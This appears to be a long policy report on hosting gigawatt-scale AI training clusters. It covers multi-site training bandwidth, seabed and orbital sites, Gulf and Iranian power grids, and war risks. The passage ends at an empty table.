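In each training step, every chip calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights, from its share of a batch of data. The chips must add their gradients together and correct the weights before any can start the next step, so one slow link delays the whole cluster.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips also pass pieces of the calculation to each other many times within a step. That traffic has to stay inside a site. But with data parallelism, a developer can keep a complete copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data, and send only the gradients between sites. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds and a step lasts several seconds. Sending the gradients is hard mainly because a gradient is as large as the model itself.

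### The bandwidth one run needs

Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, worked out the links for a 10 GW run. It chose 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, put a data center beside each one, and joined them in a ring of fiber 4,800 km long. The calculation is:

*bandwidth between neighboring sites = weights × bits per weight ÷ time allowed for the exchange*

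Epoch assumed a model of 72 trillion weights at 16 bits each and a training step about every 5 seconds. To lengthen training by at most 5 percent, the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second, which requires each link to carry about 6,000 Tbit/s. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

A one-gigawatt run needs much less. Under Epoch's other assumptions (100 days of training, with chips reaching 30 percent of their rated speed), it would train a model of about 23 trillion weights and take a step every 8.5 seconds. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, each link needs about 860 Tbit/s.

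Sites can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps. The sites then exchange the changes in their weights and apply a combined correction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into 24 slices and sends one slice per step while the chips keep computing.

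| Method, for five sites and 23 trillion weights | Data per step | Time allowed | Bandwidth per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange at every step | 363 Tbit | 0.42 seconds | 860 Tbit/s |
| One slice of 24 per step, in the background | 15 Tbit | 8.5 seconds | 1.8 Tbit/s |
| The same, with 4 bits per weight | 3.8 Tbit | 8.5 seconds | 0.4 Tbit/s |

A full exchange would need about 17 fiber pairs, while a slice would fit easily on one. At Epoch's American prices, a 1,000 km ring for the full exchange costs around $60 million, nearly all of it for burying the cable. That is probably too low, since the estimate doesn't list long-distance transceivers. But even at ten times the estimate, the ring would cost only 2 percent as much as the cluster.

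### What infrequent updates cost in quality

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and combining them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) equates going from one site to eight with losing a third of the training compute. If every doubling of the number of sites wastes an equal share of the compute, a gigawatt spread over five sites would train as well as about 730 MW in one place.

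Google's newer results are better. Douillard and colleagues compared training on eight separate groups of chips with ordinary training, using models of up to 9 billion weights. At the largest size, the separate groups averaged 68.0 on text, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on images, against 56.2. With 16 groups, quality fell slightly.

Their method also tolerates failures, because a group that stops doesn't hold up the others. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single cluster that could keep running without failed machines. The simulated failure rate was one per chip per year, nearly six times the interruption rate in Meta's 2024 run, so the gain at a real gigawatt cluster would be much smaller.

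### What developers have done so far

Large developers have already split training runs across several buildings. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, though how many and how far apart isn't known. Epoch AI says Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 and suspects that those buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested the approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

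Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer. Those deals probably cover far more than one training network, but the sum suggests that real links cost more than Epoch's estimate.

Runs with infrequent updates are much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronized training over such links. The comparison favors the new method, since nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the old one.

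The largest model trained in these runs is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training it over ordinary internet connections on up to 20 machines at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The machines exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so they spent about 5 percent of the time waiting. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, spent 18 percent of its time waiting, though its model was a seventh the size.

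Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in one place on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and the two models' training data differed. The scores therefore can't isolate the effect of distance, but they show that the method can produce a competent model by the standards of 2023.

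Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4 and a ten-thousandth of what a gigawatt cluster could do in 100 days. Nobody has publicly tested exchanging updates infrequently near that scale. A developer splitting a gigawatt between sites would probably pay for dedicated fiber and exchange gradients at every step.

A developer can do much of its work without such links, since separate sites can run separate experiments. Many models also learn from their own attempts at problems, and sites can generate those attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, spread that work across more than 800 machines for its INTELLECT-2 model.

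In November 2025, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for the next two years, because new sites were growing fast enough and a single site is simpler to run. That reasoning applies to companies that can get a gigawatt in one place.

### Five sites in one country

Five 200 MW sites in one country need the same 1.15 GW of spare firm capacity as one gigawatt site, so Paraguay would still be about 100 MW short. Splitting the cluster helps where a country has enough spare capacity but in several places, or where its lines can't bring a gigawatt to one point. None of the 23 American plants in Epoch's example had a full gigawatt to spare. In Ethiopia, splitting would make things worse, because the surplus comes from one dam.

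Splitting the cluster into 200 MW sites makes the grid-size test much easier, because losing one site changes the frequency a fifth as fast as losing a gigawatt. An isolated grid would then need about 2 GW of generators turning, which corresponds to a peak of 3 to 4 GW instead of 15 to 20 GW.

That holds only if the sites fail separately. If they exchange gradients at every step, losing one site idles the other four, just as losing one block of a single site idles the rest. If they exchange updates infrequently, the other sites keep computing, and the sites' power swings no longer line up. Exchanging gradients at every step is therefore the best method for the model but the worst for a small grid. Five sites with the same protection settings could also disconnect together after a single fault, as data centers did in Virginia, so the host would need to vary the settings.

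### Five sites in five countries

A developer could instead put each 200 MW site in a different country. Each host would then need only about 230 MW of spare firm capacity, including the reserve. The table applies this to smaller countries. The frequency figures assume an inertia constant of 4 seconds.

| Country | Power for one 200 MW site | Frequency change if the site drops off (Hz per second) | Result on power and grid |
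|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Enough for two, for a few years | 0.2 | Passes now |
| Ethiopia | Enough beside the new dam | roughly 0.5 to 0.8 | Passes beside the dam |
| Iceland | Needs a new power plant | 0.5 | Passes after building |
| Kenya | Needs a new power plant | 1.0 | Borderline after building |
| Laos | Short in dry months | Small while linked to Thailand | Passes only with imports |
| Bhutan | Short in winter | Small while linked to India | Passes only with imports |

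Bhutan and Laos still lack enough power of their own for a 200 MW site. Iceland gains the most from the smaller size, since its largest smelter already draws well over twice that much.

Developers are also building at this size abroad. The 230 MW planned at Narvik, the 280 MW contracted in Johor, the 304 MW first phase at Ekibastuz and the 286 MW promised at Yguazú add up to 1.1 GW. They belong to different companies, and none was designed to train a model jointly with the others.

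Exchanging gradients between such places at every step would take more than four cables with the capacity of MAREA on every sea crossing. Even the 1.8 Tbit/s needed for infrequent updates is over twice Paraguay's present international bandwidth, though a developer could buy that much. The run would depend on five governments instead of one, but it could continue at four fifths of its size if one of them withdrew. Chips would be no easier to get, because the five sites together would need as many as a single site.

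### What five sites cost

The extra equipment is a modest expense, as these rough estimates show.

| Item | One site | Five sites | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers, with a spare at each site | 5 | 10 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Fiber ring of 1,000 km | None | 1 | About $60 million |
| 34 MW turbines, if there is no grid | 38 | 50 | About $1 billion |
| Operating staff | 300 to 550 | Around 750 | $30 to $70 million a year |

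Splitting the cluster across five sites adds the most cost in turbines, because the five small power plants can't share spares. The total amount of cooling equipment stays about the same because it depends on the heat removed, though each site needs its own spare chillers and pumps. Each site would need at most a fifth of the water, which a small town could supply more easily. One construction crew could build the sites in turn, which would take longer but suit a country with few electricians.

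The developer would also need five sets of permits and five grid connections. Epoch AI reports that US connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, so a site just under that size might open sooner.

Lost efficiency could cost more than all of this. If infrequent updates wasted 27 percent of the computing, the loss would be about $2.3 billion a year at Epoch's annual cost for a gigawatt site. Dedicated fiber within one country avoids the loss, so a host with enough total power has good reason to keep all five sites inside its borders.

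### Underwater sites

An underwater data center is a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed. Seawater cools it, and a cable from shore brings power and data. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found only one company running them commercially, the Chinese firm Highlander. Its partly submerged Shanghai site opened in May 2026 and was drawing 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW. Its modules off Hainan hold about 400 servers each.

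Microsoft ran a 240 kW underwater data center in a capsule off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Under 1 percent of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and nobody disturbed the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

Building a capsule takes different skills from building on land. Teague and colleagues count 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls. They estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables.

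Teague and colleagues also asked whether 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, drawing 150 to 200 MW, could train a model on the seabed. Power and cooling look manageable, and undersea cables already carry a gigawatt. Repairs are the main obstacle. Technicians on land constantly reseat transceivers, clean fiber ends and replace failed parts, but a sealed capsule would have to be raised to the surface first. An operator could install many spare links and chips, but the researchers think only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could manage such a project.

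A gigawatt would take more than 400 seabed units the size of the one running at Shanghai. Seabed sites also do little to help a country that lacks power, because nearly all of them draw it from the shore. Their advantage is easier cooling, but cooling rarely stops a project on land.

### Floating and orbital sites

Floating data centers are easier to repair, and a shipyard can build them far from the host country, but the plans are still small. NetworkOcean, an American start-up, has discussed barges of 200 MW or more, but Teague and colleagues report that it had not deployed its 0.5 MW test capsule, and two California agencies said it lacked permits. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, a sister company of the power-ship operator Karpowership, announced a floating data center of 20 to 73 MW for 2027. A barge moored beside a floating power plant could in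 principle serve a country with a weak grid, though the plant would still need fuel deliveries.

Orbital data centers have barely started. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two test satellites in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. A gigawatt in orbit would need around 3 square kilometers of solar panels, and the racks alone would weigh about 20 times as much as the International Space Station. Only a few countries could launch that much, and all of them could build the cluster more easily on the ground.

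## Gulf states: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is probably closer to hosting a gigawatt cluster than any other country outside the United States and China. It has natural gas, sunshine, money and a gigawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has a grid at least twice as large but has built less for AI so far. Both countries are within range of the missiles and drones that Iran has been firing at Gulf states since a war began in February 2026.

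### The Emirati power balance

The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, including about 3 TWh in data centers (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). A one-gigawatt cluster running constantly would add 5 percent to national consumption and roughly quadruple the data centers' share. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have five times that capacity and would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country does now.

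Average demand is about 20 GW, but air conditioning pushes the summer peak much higher. If the average is 60 to 65 percent of the peak, which is plausible for a Gulf country, the peak is 30 to 33 GW and a cluster would add about 3 percent. Many gas plants are idle in winter, so the cluster would need new capacity mainly for the summer.

Two projects should provide the power. One is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, near the campus. The other, due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries and is meant to supply 1 GW day and night. At PJM's percentages for simple gas turbines, the gas plant counts as 670 to 790 MW of firm capacity. If the solar project delivers its full gigawatt, the two together provide about 1.7 GW, enough for a one-gigawatt cluster, which needs 1.15 GW with its reserve. The 5 GW campus would need 5.75 GW, so most of it still has no matching new power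 plants.

### How 5.2 GW of solar becomes 1 GW of steady power

A solar farm reaches its rated output only around midday. In Abu Dhabi, panels that turn to follow the sun produce about as much in an average day as they would in six hours at full output:

*produced: 5.2 GW × 6 hours ≈ 31 GWh a day; needed: 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 GWh a day*

The panels produce at least a gigawatt for about ten hours a day and can supply the load directly during that time. The batteries cover the other 14 hours. They lose roughly 12 percent of the energy that passes through them, so they have to take in about 16 GWh to return 14. The panels therefore have to generate about 26 GWh a day rather than 24.

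| Day | Solar output (GWh) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31 | 5 GWh to spare |
| Clear day in midwinter | about 25 | Roughly breaks even |
| Dust storm that halves the average | about 16 | About 9 GWh short |

These estimates, based on typical sunshine and battery losses, explain the size of the project's panels and batteries. The panels' capacity has to be five times the load because the farm must generate nearly a full day's energy even on the shortest days. The batteries hold 19 GWh instead of 14 because they lose capacity with use, and the extra should let them supply the load through the night for perhaps a decade.

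After a dust storm, the grid has to supply the missing 9 GWh, and the UAE has enough gas plants to do it. A country without them would need backup turbines with nearly enough capacity to power the whole cluster. The project costs about $6 billion, so copying it elsewhere would add around a fifth to the price of a cluster, excluding backup.

### Grid, fuel and access

The Emirati grid already has to withstand the sudden loss of a 1.4 GW reactor at the Barakah nuclear plant, so a one-gigawatt cluster disconnecting would not be its largest single loss. Its demand probably falls to a little over 10 GW in winter, which is about the minimum an isolated grid would need to host a cluster this size, and lines to neighboring Gulf states add some support.

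The UAE has large gas reserves, but it burns more gas than it produces and relies on around 20 bcm a year piped from Qatar. A cluster running entirely on gas would burn about a tenth of that amount.

Cooling, cables and construction crews are not obstacles in Abu Dhabi. Fujairah, where the cables land, also has a container port outside the Strait of Hormuz. In peacetime, the UAE could host a gigawatt cluster now, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues give it the shortest time to power of the ten countries they assess.

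### Stargate UAE

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 MW was due in 2026.

That first part is well advanced. In February 2026 the builder, ALEC, reported that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was under way (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). The first advanced chips had reached the country by May, according to the Emirati ambassador to Washington (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). By August, workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside. Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the data center company building the campus, said the company would hand over capacity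 to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)).

Apparently no one had announced by early December that the 200 MW was running. OpenAI already serves its models from chips in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), but the announcement didn't name the site, and the chips could be in one of Khazna's many other data centers.

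Epoch AI projects that the other 800 MW will be finished by early 2028, bringing the site to 1,000 MW of IT power. The first 200 MW has taken about 19 months since the project's announcement, so meeting that date would require building more than five times as fast. American sites have accelerated similarly after their first phase, but this site is being built in a war zone.

### The war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. The two sides agreed to a truce in April and a framework deal in June, but the deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to AWP's *Iran will US-Seeblockade durchbrechen*. In July the American military reimposed a blockade on Iranian ports, which set off new strikes on states hosting American troops (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after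 Tehran's attacks on ships*, 2026). On December 1, President Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials answered that if Iran can't export oil, nobody in the region will, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

Iranian attacks hit data centers almost immediately. In March they damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

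According to the Kyrgyz news site 24.KG, an Iranian army spokesman claimed in July that Iran had destroyed a large Emirati data center that the United States, Europe and Israel had spent twenty years building. He gave no evidence. Jasmin says all of Khazna's data centers kept running throughout, so the claim was either false or exaggerated the damage to Amazon's sites.

The war has also disrupted infrastructure that a construction project depends on. On March 14, Iran told people to evacuate three major Emirati ports (Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026)). Three days later, a drone set fire to an oil tank farm at Fujairah, and the UAE briefly closed its airspace, according to a later edition of Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026). Fujairah is the port the UAE would use if Hormuz closed. A drone attack also halted production at the Shah gas field in Abu Dhabi.

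Jasmin says the campus had no delivery delays because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in storage on site. That helps the first 200 MW more than the rest, because transformers and turbines for later buildings still have to arrive by sea, and shipping has become much more expensive. The head of Abu Dhabi's state oil company said in November that shipping and logistics had risen from 5 to 30 percent of the cost of a barrel of oil, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. Executives of ExxonMobil and Chevron canceled trips to Abu Dhabi that week over security concerns, though OpenAI's Sam Altman still went.

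### Breaking up the campus

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans because of the war. Four of them expected a network of data centers around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials were considering installing interceptors and jamming equipment and putting some buildings underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data might go inside the mountains of the northern emirates.

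The sources were anonymous, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Both accounts could be true, since two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at its present site with added protection. In that case, the gigawatt cluster would stay on one site, and the UAE would spread out only the other 4 GW.

The UAE could split even the first gigawatt across several sites and still train one model, because its main cities and mountains are close enough together to link with dedicated fiber. But a strike that took one site offline would stop training at the others until the software reorganized the run.

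Building underground protects the chips, which are most of the cluster's value, but the dry coolers that remove a gigawatt of heat need open air, and the substations and power plants will mostly be outdoors too. An attack that destroyed the transformers would stop training even if the chips survived. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection has to extend to "substations, cable routes and subsea links" (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)).

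### What the war costs a developer

Before accounting for the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues valued a 100 MW site in the UAE about 3.5 percent above one in the United States. The table lists the assumptions in their two war scenarios.

| Scenario | Delay | Extra cost of buildings and power equipment | War insurance, per year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
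| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

The war has lasted longer than the short scenario implied, but the first phase of Stargate UAE doesn't seem to have slipped by even six months. The insurance assumption looks too mild for either case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insuring $100 million of Gulf property rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after the fighting began. If that is an annual price, insuring a site with one gigawatt of IT power, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion, would cost $1.9 billion a year and raise the site's annual cost by 22 percent. Prices may have fallen since. A state-backed project could also go uninsured, but the Emirati government would then carry the risk of losing the cluster.

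These costs will matter more to a commercial developer that can choose between countries than to a government that wants the cluster in its own country. Even in the long-war case, the UAE is only a somewhat worse investment.

### Whether defense is a physical condition

A cluster that can't be defended might seem no more feasible than one without electricity. Air defenses don't have to fail often for a site to be hit. If they stop 95 percent of drones, an attack with 20 drones has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through:

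*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If defenders intercept 99 percent of drones, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 18 percent, but an attacker can raise it back to 63 percent by sending 100 drones. These calculations assume that each interception is independent. An undetected drone is worse than one that a missile misses. Ya Libnan reports that a US Army investigation found that American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian weapons in the war's first hours, but the drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait went undetected.

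A single hit would destroy only part of a gigawatt site. Each building at Stargate UAE holds about 100 MW, so losing one would cost close to $4 billion but leave nine tenths of the cluster intact. A hit on the main substation could be worse, because large transformers take a long time to replace. Storing spare transformers some distance away would be an inexpensive precaution.

Defense also differs from the other conditions because it depends on who is attacking. No small country could protect a gigawatt of outdoor cooling equipment from the United States Air Force, so if a site had to withstand any attacker, only a few military powers could host a cluster. It makes more sense to call a threatened site feasible as long as repairs can keep up with the likely damage. The UAE has met that test so far. Iran has damaged Amazon's buildings there but hasn't stopped construction of the campus, though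 it may not have tried very hard.

Much of that protection depends on the United States. The UAE buys its long-range interceptors mainly from American suppliers, and American forces help track incoming missiles. If the UAE hosted a cluster in defiance of an agreement that the United States supported, Washington could delay the resupply of interceptors, leaving the site more vulnerable to Iranian attack.

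### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's summer demand peaks at around 70 GW or more, so a gigawatt cluster would add less than 1.5 percent, about as much as normal growth adds in a few months. Even on a winter night, the country has far more generation running than the 10 GW an isolated grid needs to host such a cluster. The threshold for an isolated grid applies because the Saudi grid runs at 60 Hz and its neighbors' grids at 50 Hz, so the links between them use direct current and add no inertia.

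Fuel supplies are tighter in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. Saudi Arabia uses all the gas it produces and burns crude oil in its power stations every summer. It is replacing oil with new gas plants, solar farms and large batteries, mostly Chinese-made. A developer could copy Abu Dhabi's solar project in the Saudi desert, where land is plentiful, or pay the state to burn a little more oil.

Humain, the AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, plans about 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 and around 6 GW by 2034. Its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to start with up to 100 MW each in early 2026, and it has agreed to build a 500 MW site for xAI. Humain has said more about the chips for these sites than about the power plants that would supply them. Another company, DataVolt, has proposed a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, with a first phase in 2028.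 None of these Saudi projects is as far along as Stargate UAE.

Saudi Arabia's size gives it somewhat better protection from Iran. Al Dhafra is only about 250 km from the Iranian coast, while Riyadh is about 600 km away, so a drone flying at 180 km an hour would take more than three hours to reach it. Dammam, in the Eastern Province, lacks this advantage. The Saudi military intercepted a dozen drones in that province on a single morning in March, according to Associated Press. The west coast faces a shipping risk because the Houthis declared a blockade of Saudi shipping in the Red Sea in July and some vessels changed course, 24.KG reported, citing Reuters.

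Saudi Arabia has the power, grid size and cooling to host a gigawatt cluster now, and the interior around Riyadh is probably the safest place in the Gulf to put one. The evidence is weaker than for the UAE because nobody has yet built a site of even a few hundred megawatts in Saudi Arabia, so an outside developer would have to trust Saudi schedules without a finished example.

### Qatar and Kuwait

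Qatar has far more gas than a cluster could use, but its grid peaks at only about 10 GW, so a gigawatt customer would need its own power plant, steadied by batteries. Its sovereign wealth fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture in December 2025. Kuwait's grid is larger, with a peak of around 18 GW, but it has cut off customers on hot days in recent summers and imports gas to run its power stations. It would need new plants for its own citizens before it could supply a cluster. In July 2026 Iran targeted both countries, along with Bahrain, Oman and Jordan (Associated Press' *US attacks Iran over ship being hit in Strait of Hormuz* (2026)), and neither has much territory to put a site out of range. Both could host a gigawatt cluster after about five years of building, though Qatar is better placed.

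### If the United States refused

American approval is the condition that the Gulf states would find hardest to replace. Advanced NVIDIA chips need an American export license to enter the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each for G42 and Humain, enough to fill only about 90 MW per company. Filling a gigawatt would take around ten times as many, so a site would need further American approval as it grew. American companies can also get licenses for chips they run in the Gulf, but the American government then has legal power over the operator as well as the hardware.

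In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters. "We are not hedging," its ambassador said in May. If Washington withdrew its approval before the chips arrived, the UAE would be left with powered buildings and few chips to put in them. If it withdrew approval afterwards, OpenAI and Oracle would probably have to leave. G42 and Khazna have engineers who could keep the buildings running, but few with experience of training runs on hundreds of thousands of chips.

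An American refusal alone would affect the power supply less. Most of the electricity would remain available because the Barakah reactors came from South Korea and Chinese firms supply the panels and batteries for the solar project. China could hurt the project only by withholding batteries or panels before 2027.

A Gulf government could try to switch to Huawei's chips, and could easily afford them. But China would have to divert several hundred thousand chips from its own developers, or more if each did less work than an NVIDIA chip. The UAE would also lose the American partnership its air defenses depend on, while still within range of Iranian attack. Saudi Arabia would face nearly the same choice.

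## Sanctioned states: Russia and Iran

The United States and its allies ban sales of AI chips and much power equipment to Russia and Iran, so their foreign suppliers are mostly Chinese. Both countries generate far more electricity than a cluster would use, but Iran can't meet its own citizens' demand at peak hours, and Russia has spare power in only a few regions.

### Iran's missing third

Iran's power plants have a combined rated capacity of 100 GW, according to an official quoted in Iran Daily's *National power generation capacity hits 100,000 MW despite war*. The research center of Iran's parliament expected them to deliver at most 68.4 GW at once in the summer of 2026, against a peak demand of about 82 GW. The expected shortfall was 13.6 GW, or 17 percent of demand, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran’s blackout-prone power grid* (2026).

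Allowing for a 15 percent reserve margin, Iran was about 26 GW short of firm capacity even without a cluster. Nearly a third of its installed capacity was unavailable at the peak, and the table gives a rough breakdown of that missing capacity.

| Cause | Estimated loss (GW) |
|---|---|
| Plants severely damaged in the war | 4.5 |
| Dams short of water | 6 to 8 |
| Solar and wind farms below their rated output | 2 to 5 |
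| Gas turbines weakened by heat and altitude | 6 to 9 |
| Breakdowns, old age, repairs and lack of fuel | 5 to 13 |

Only the first row comes from an official count. The dam estimate assumes that about 12 GW of turbines could run at a third to a half of their rating. *Iran's energy growth slows to a crawl as demand races ahead* (Khatinoglu, 2026) reports from Energy Institute statistics that Iranian hydropower produced 34 TWh in 2019 but only 12 TWh in 2025, after a second year of severe drought. The heat estimate assumes that about 50 GW of gas turbines lose 12 to 18 percent of their output on a hot day. Many of them are on Iran's high plateau, where thin air lowers their output even in winter.

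The last row is the hardest to break down. Old plants fail more often and burn more fuel. Shokri, writing for the Stimson Center in 2025, put the average efficiency of Iran's thermal plants below 40 percent and its power line losses at up to 13 percent. Khatinoglu reports that Iran needs about 7 percent more generation each year to keep up with demand, but generation rose by only 1 percent in 2025. That year, Iran imported more electricity than it exported for the first time.

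### War damage and fuel

American and Israeli strikes between February 28 and April 7, 2026, damaged power plants with a combined capacity of 7 GW, according to a deputy energy minister quoted by Trend. By early June, engineers had restored 2.5 GW. The strikes also hit about 2,000 grid facilities. Crews repaired most of them quickly but postponed some work until after the summer, because taking equipment out of service in July would have worsened the shortage.

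Strikes on gas processing did more lasting harm. Gas supplied 85 percent of Iran's electricity in 2022, according to American figures in Libnanews' *Iran*. On March 17, Israel hit the South Pars gas field and knocked out about 230 million cubic meters a day of processing capacity, of which about 130 million was still offline in late November (The National, *Iran imposes power cuts as energy crisis worsens*, 2026). At the efficiency of Iran's power plants, a cluster would burn about 6 million cubic meters a day, so the capacity still offline in November could have fueled more than twenty clusters.

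Iran therefore runs short twice a year, in summer because it lacks working power plants and in winter because homes and power plants compete for gas. Officials expect this winter's gas shortage to reach 400 to 530 million cubic meters a day, according to Eurasia Review's *Iran Braces For Winter Gas Shortages As War Damage Deepens Energy Crisis*. The lower figure is more than half of the country's average daily production. Power plants will burn mazut, a heavy and dirty fuel oil, to cover part of the gap.

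### The surplus in April

On April 8, a day after the ceasefire, Energy Minister Abbas Aliabadi said Iran had surplus generating capacity. He was probably right that week, because Iranians use little heating or air conditioning in April. The country's average annual load is about 45 GW, well below what its plants could deliver even after the strikes. Aliabadi warned that the surplus was "heavily dependent on consumption levels", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's power grid stable but energy minister warns of summer pressure* (2026).

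A cluster that ran only in spring and autumn would stand idle for about half the year. At Epoch AI's figure for the annual cost of a site with one gigawatt of IT power, that would waste more than $4 billion a year.

### Iran's bitcoin miners

Iran legalized bitcoin mining in 2019, then banned it for four months in 2021 when the grid ran short of power. Most miners never got a license. In August 2025, an official at Tehran's power distribution company said the country had about 427,000 machines, 95 percent of them illegal, with a combined load of around 1,400 MW.

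If the official is right, Iran already powers more than a gigawatt of computing around the clock, mostly without the government's permission. A load of that size evidently doesn't bring down the Iranian grid. But the miners contribute to blackouts for everyone else, and the government can't promise their power to a cluster unless it can find them and switch them off.

### Putting a cluster ahead of citizens

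A government willing to cut off households can free up a gigawatt for a cluster. Tavanir, Iran's state electricity company, began rolling cuts on November 22, at first for up to two hours every other day. Its chief executive said the cuts were meant to protect the productive sectors of the economy, according to The National. The government could protect a cluster in the same way.

The burden on each household would be small. In the summer of 2026, a gigawatt-scale cluster would have raised Iran's electricity shortage by 7 percent. If all customers had shared the shortage equally through two-hour power cuts, the cluster would have lengthened each cut by about nine minutes. Over a year, it would use as much electricity as two million Iranians, including their share of industrial use.

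The political damage could be much larger. Blackouts have already caused public anger, and the government has had to close offices in extreme weather, according to The Straits Times' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*. People who accept cuts to keep hospitals and factories running might not accept them for a computing center. The government has also favored households before. In May 2025 it ordered heavy industry to cut its electricity use by 90 percent, Shokri reports.

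The cluster could also be included in the power cuts. A two-hour cut every day would reduce its computing by about 8 percent, a loss worth around $700 million a year. A determined state might still prefer that loss to the resentment an exemption would cause.

Iran's enemies are a more serious problem for a cluster than its citizens are. Aliabadi said in August that even a full-scale American attack couldn't bring down the country's power network, because its plants and lines are widely spread (Press TV's *Energy minister* (2026)). Press TV is a state broadcaster and the claim suits the government, but the reasoning is sound for a grid. It doesn't apply to a cluster on one site, which has a gigawatt of cooling equipment outdoors.

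### The case for Siberia

Optimists about Russia point to its cold air and cheap hydropower. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* that outdoor air can cool servers there for eight or nine months a year and that electricity in the Far East's special economic zones costs 4.5 to 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By his figures, running a 10 MW server farm costs about $475,000 a month in Siberia and over $1.1 million in Shanghai. He adds that a crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining has freed 1.5 to 2 GW for data centers, which Chinese companies are coming to use.

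At a gigawatt, the price difference is worth about $750 million a year, or 9 percent of a cluster's annual cost, which is a real but not decisive advantage. Chips cost far more than power at an AI site, although Aris calls electricity the dominant cost of running data centers. Shanghai is also the wrong comparison, because Chinese companies build their largest sites in places such as Inner Mongolia, where power is much cheaper.

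Russia's energy ministry wants AI sites in Siberia because training doesn't need to be close to users, according to ServerNews. The ministry also admits that sites of 200 to 300 MW need much more new infrastructure than 30 MW sites.

### How much power Russian data centers use

Official figures for the load today differ by a factor of five, mainly because some of them include cryptocurrency mining.

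| Who gives the figure | Load now | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
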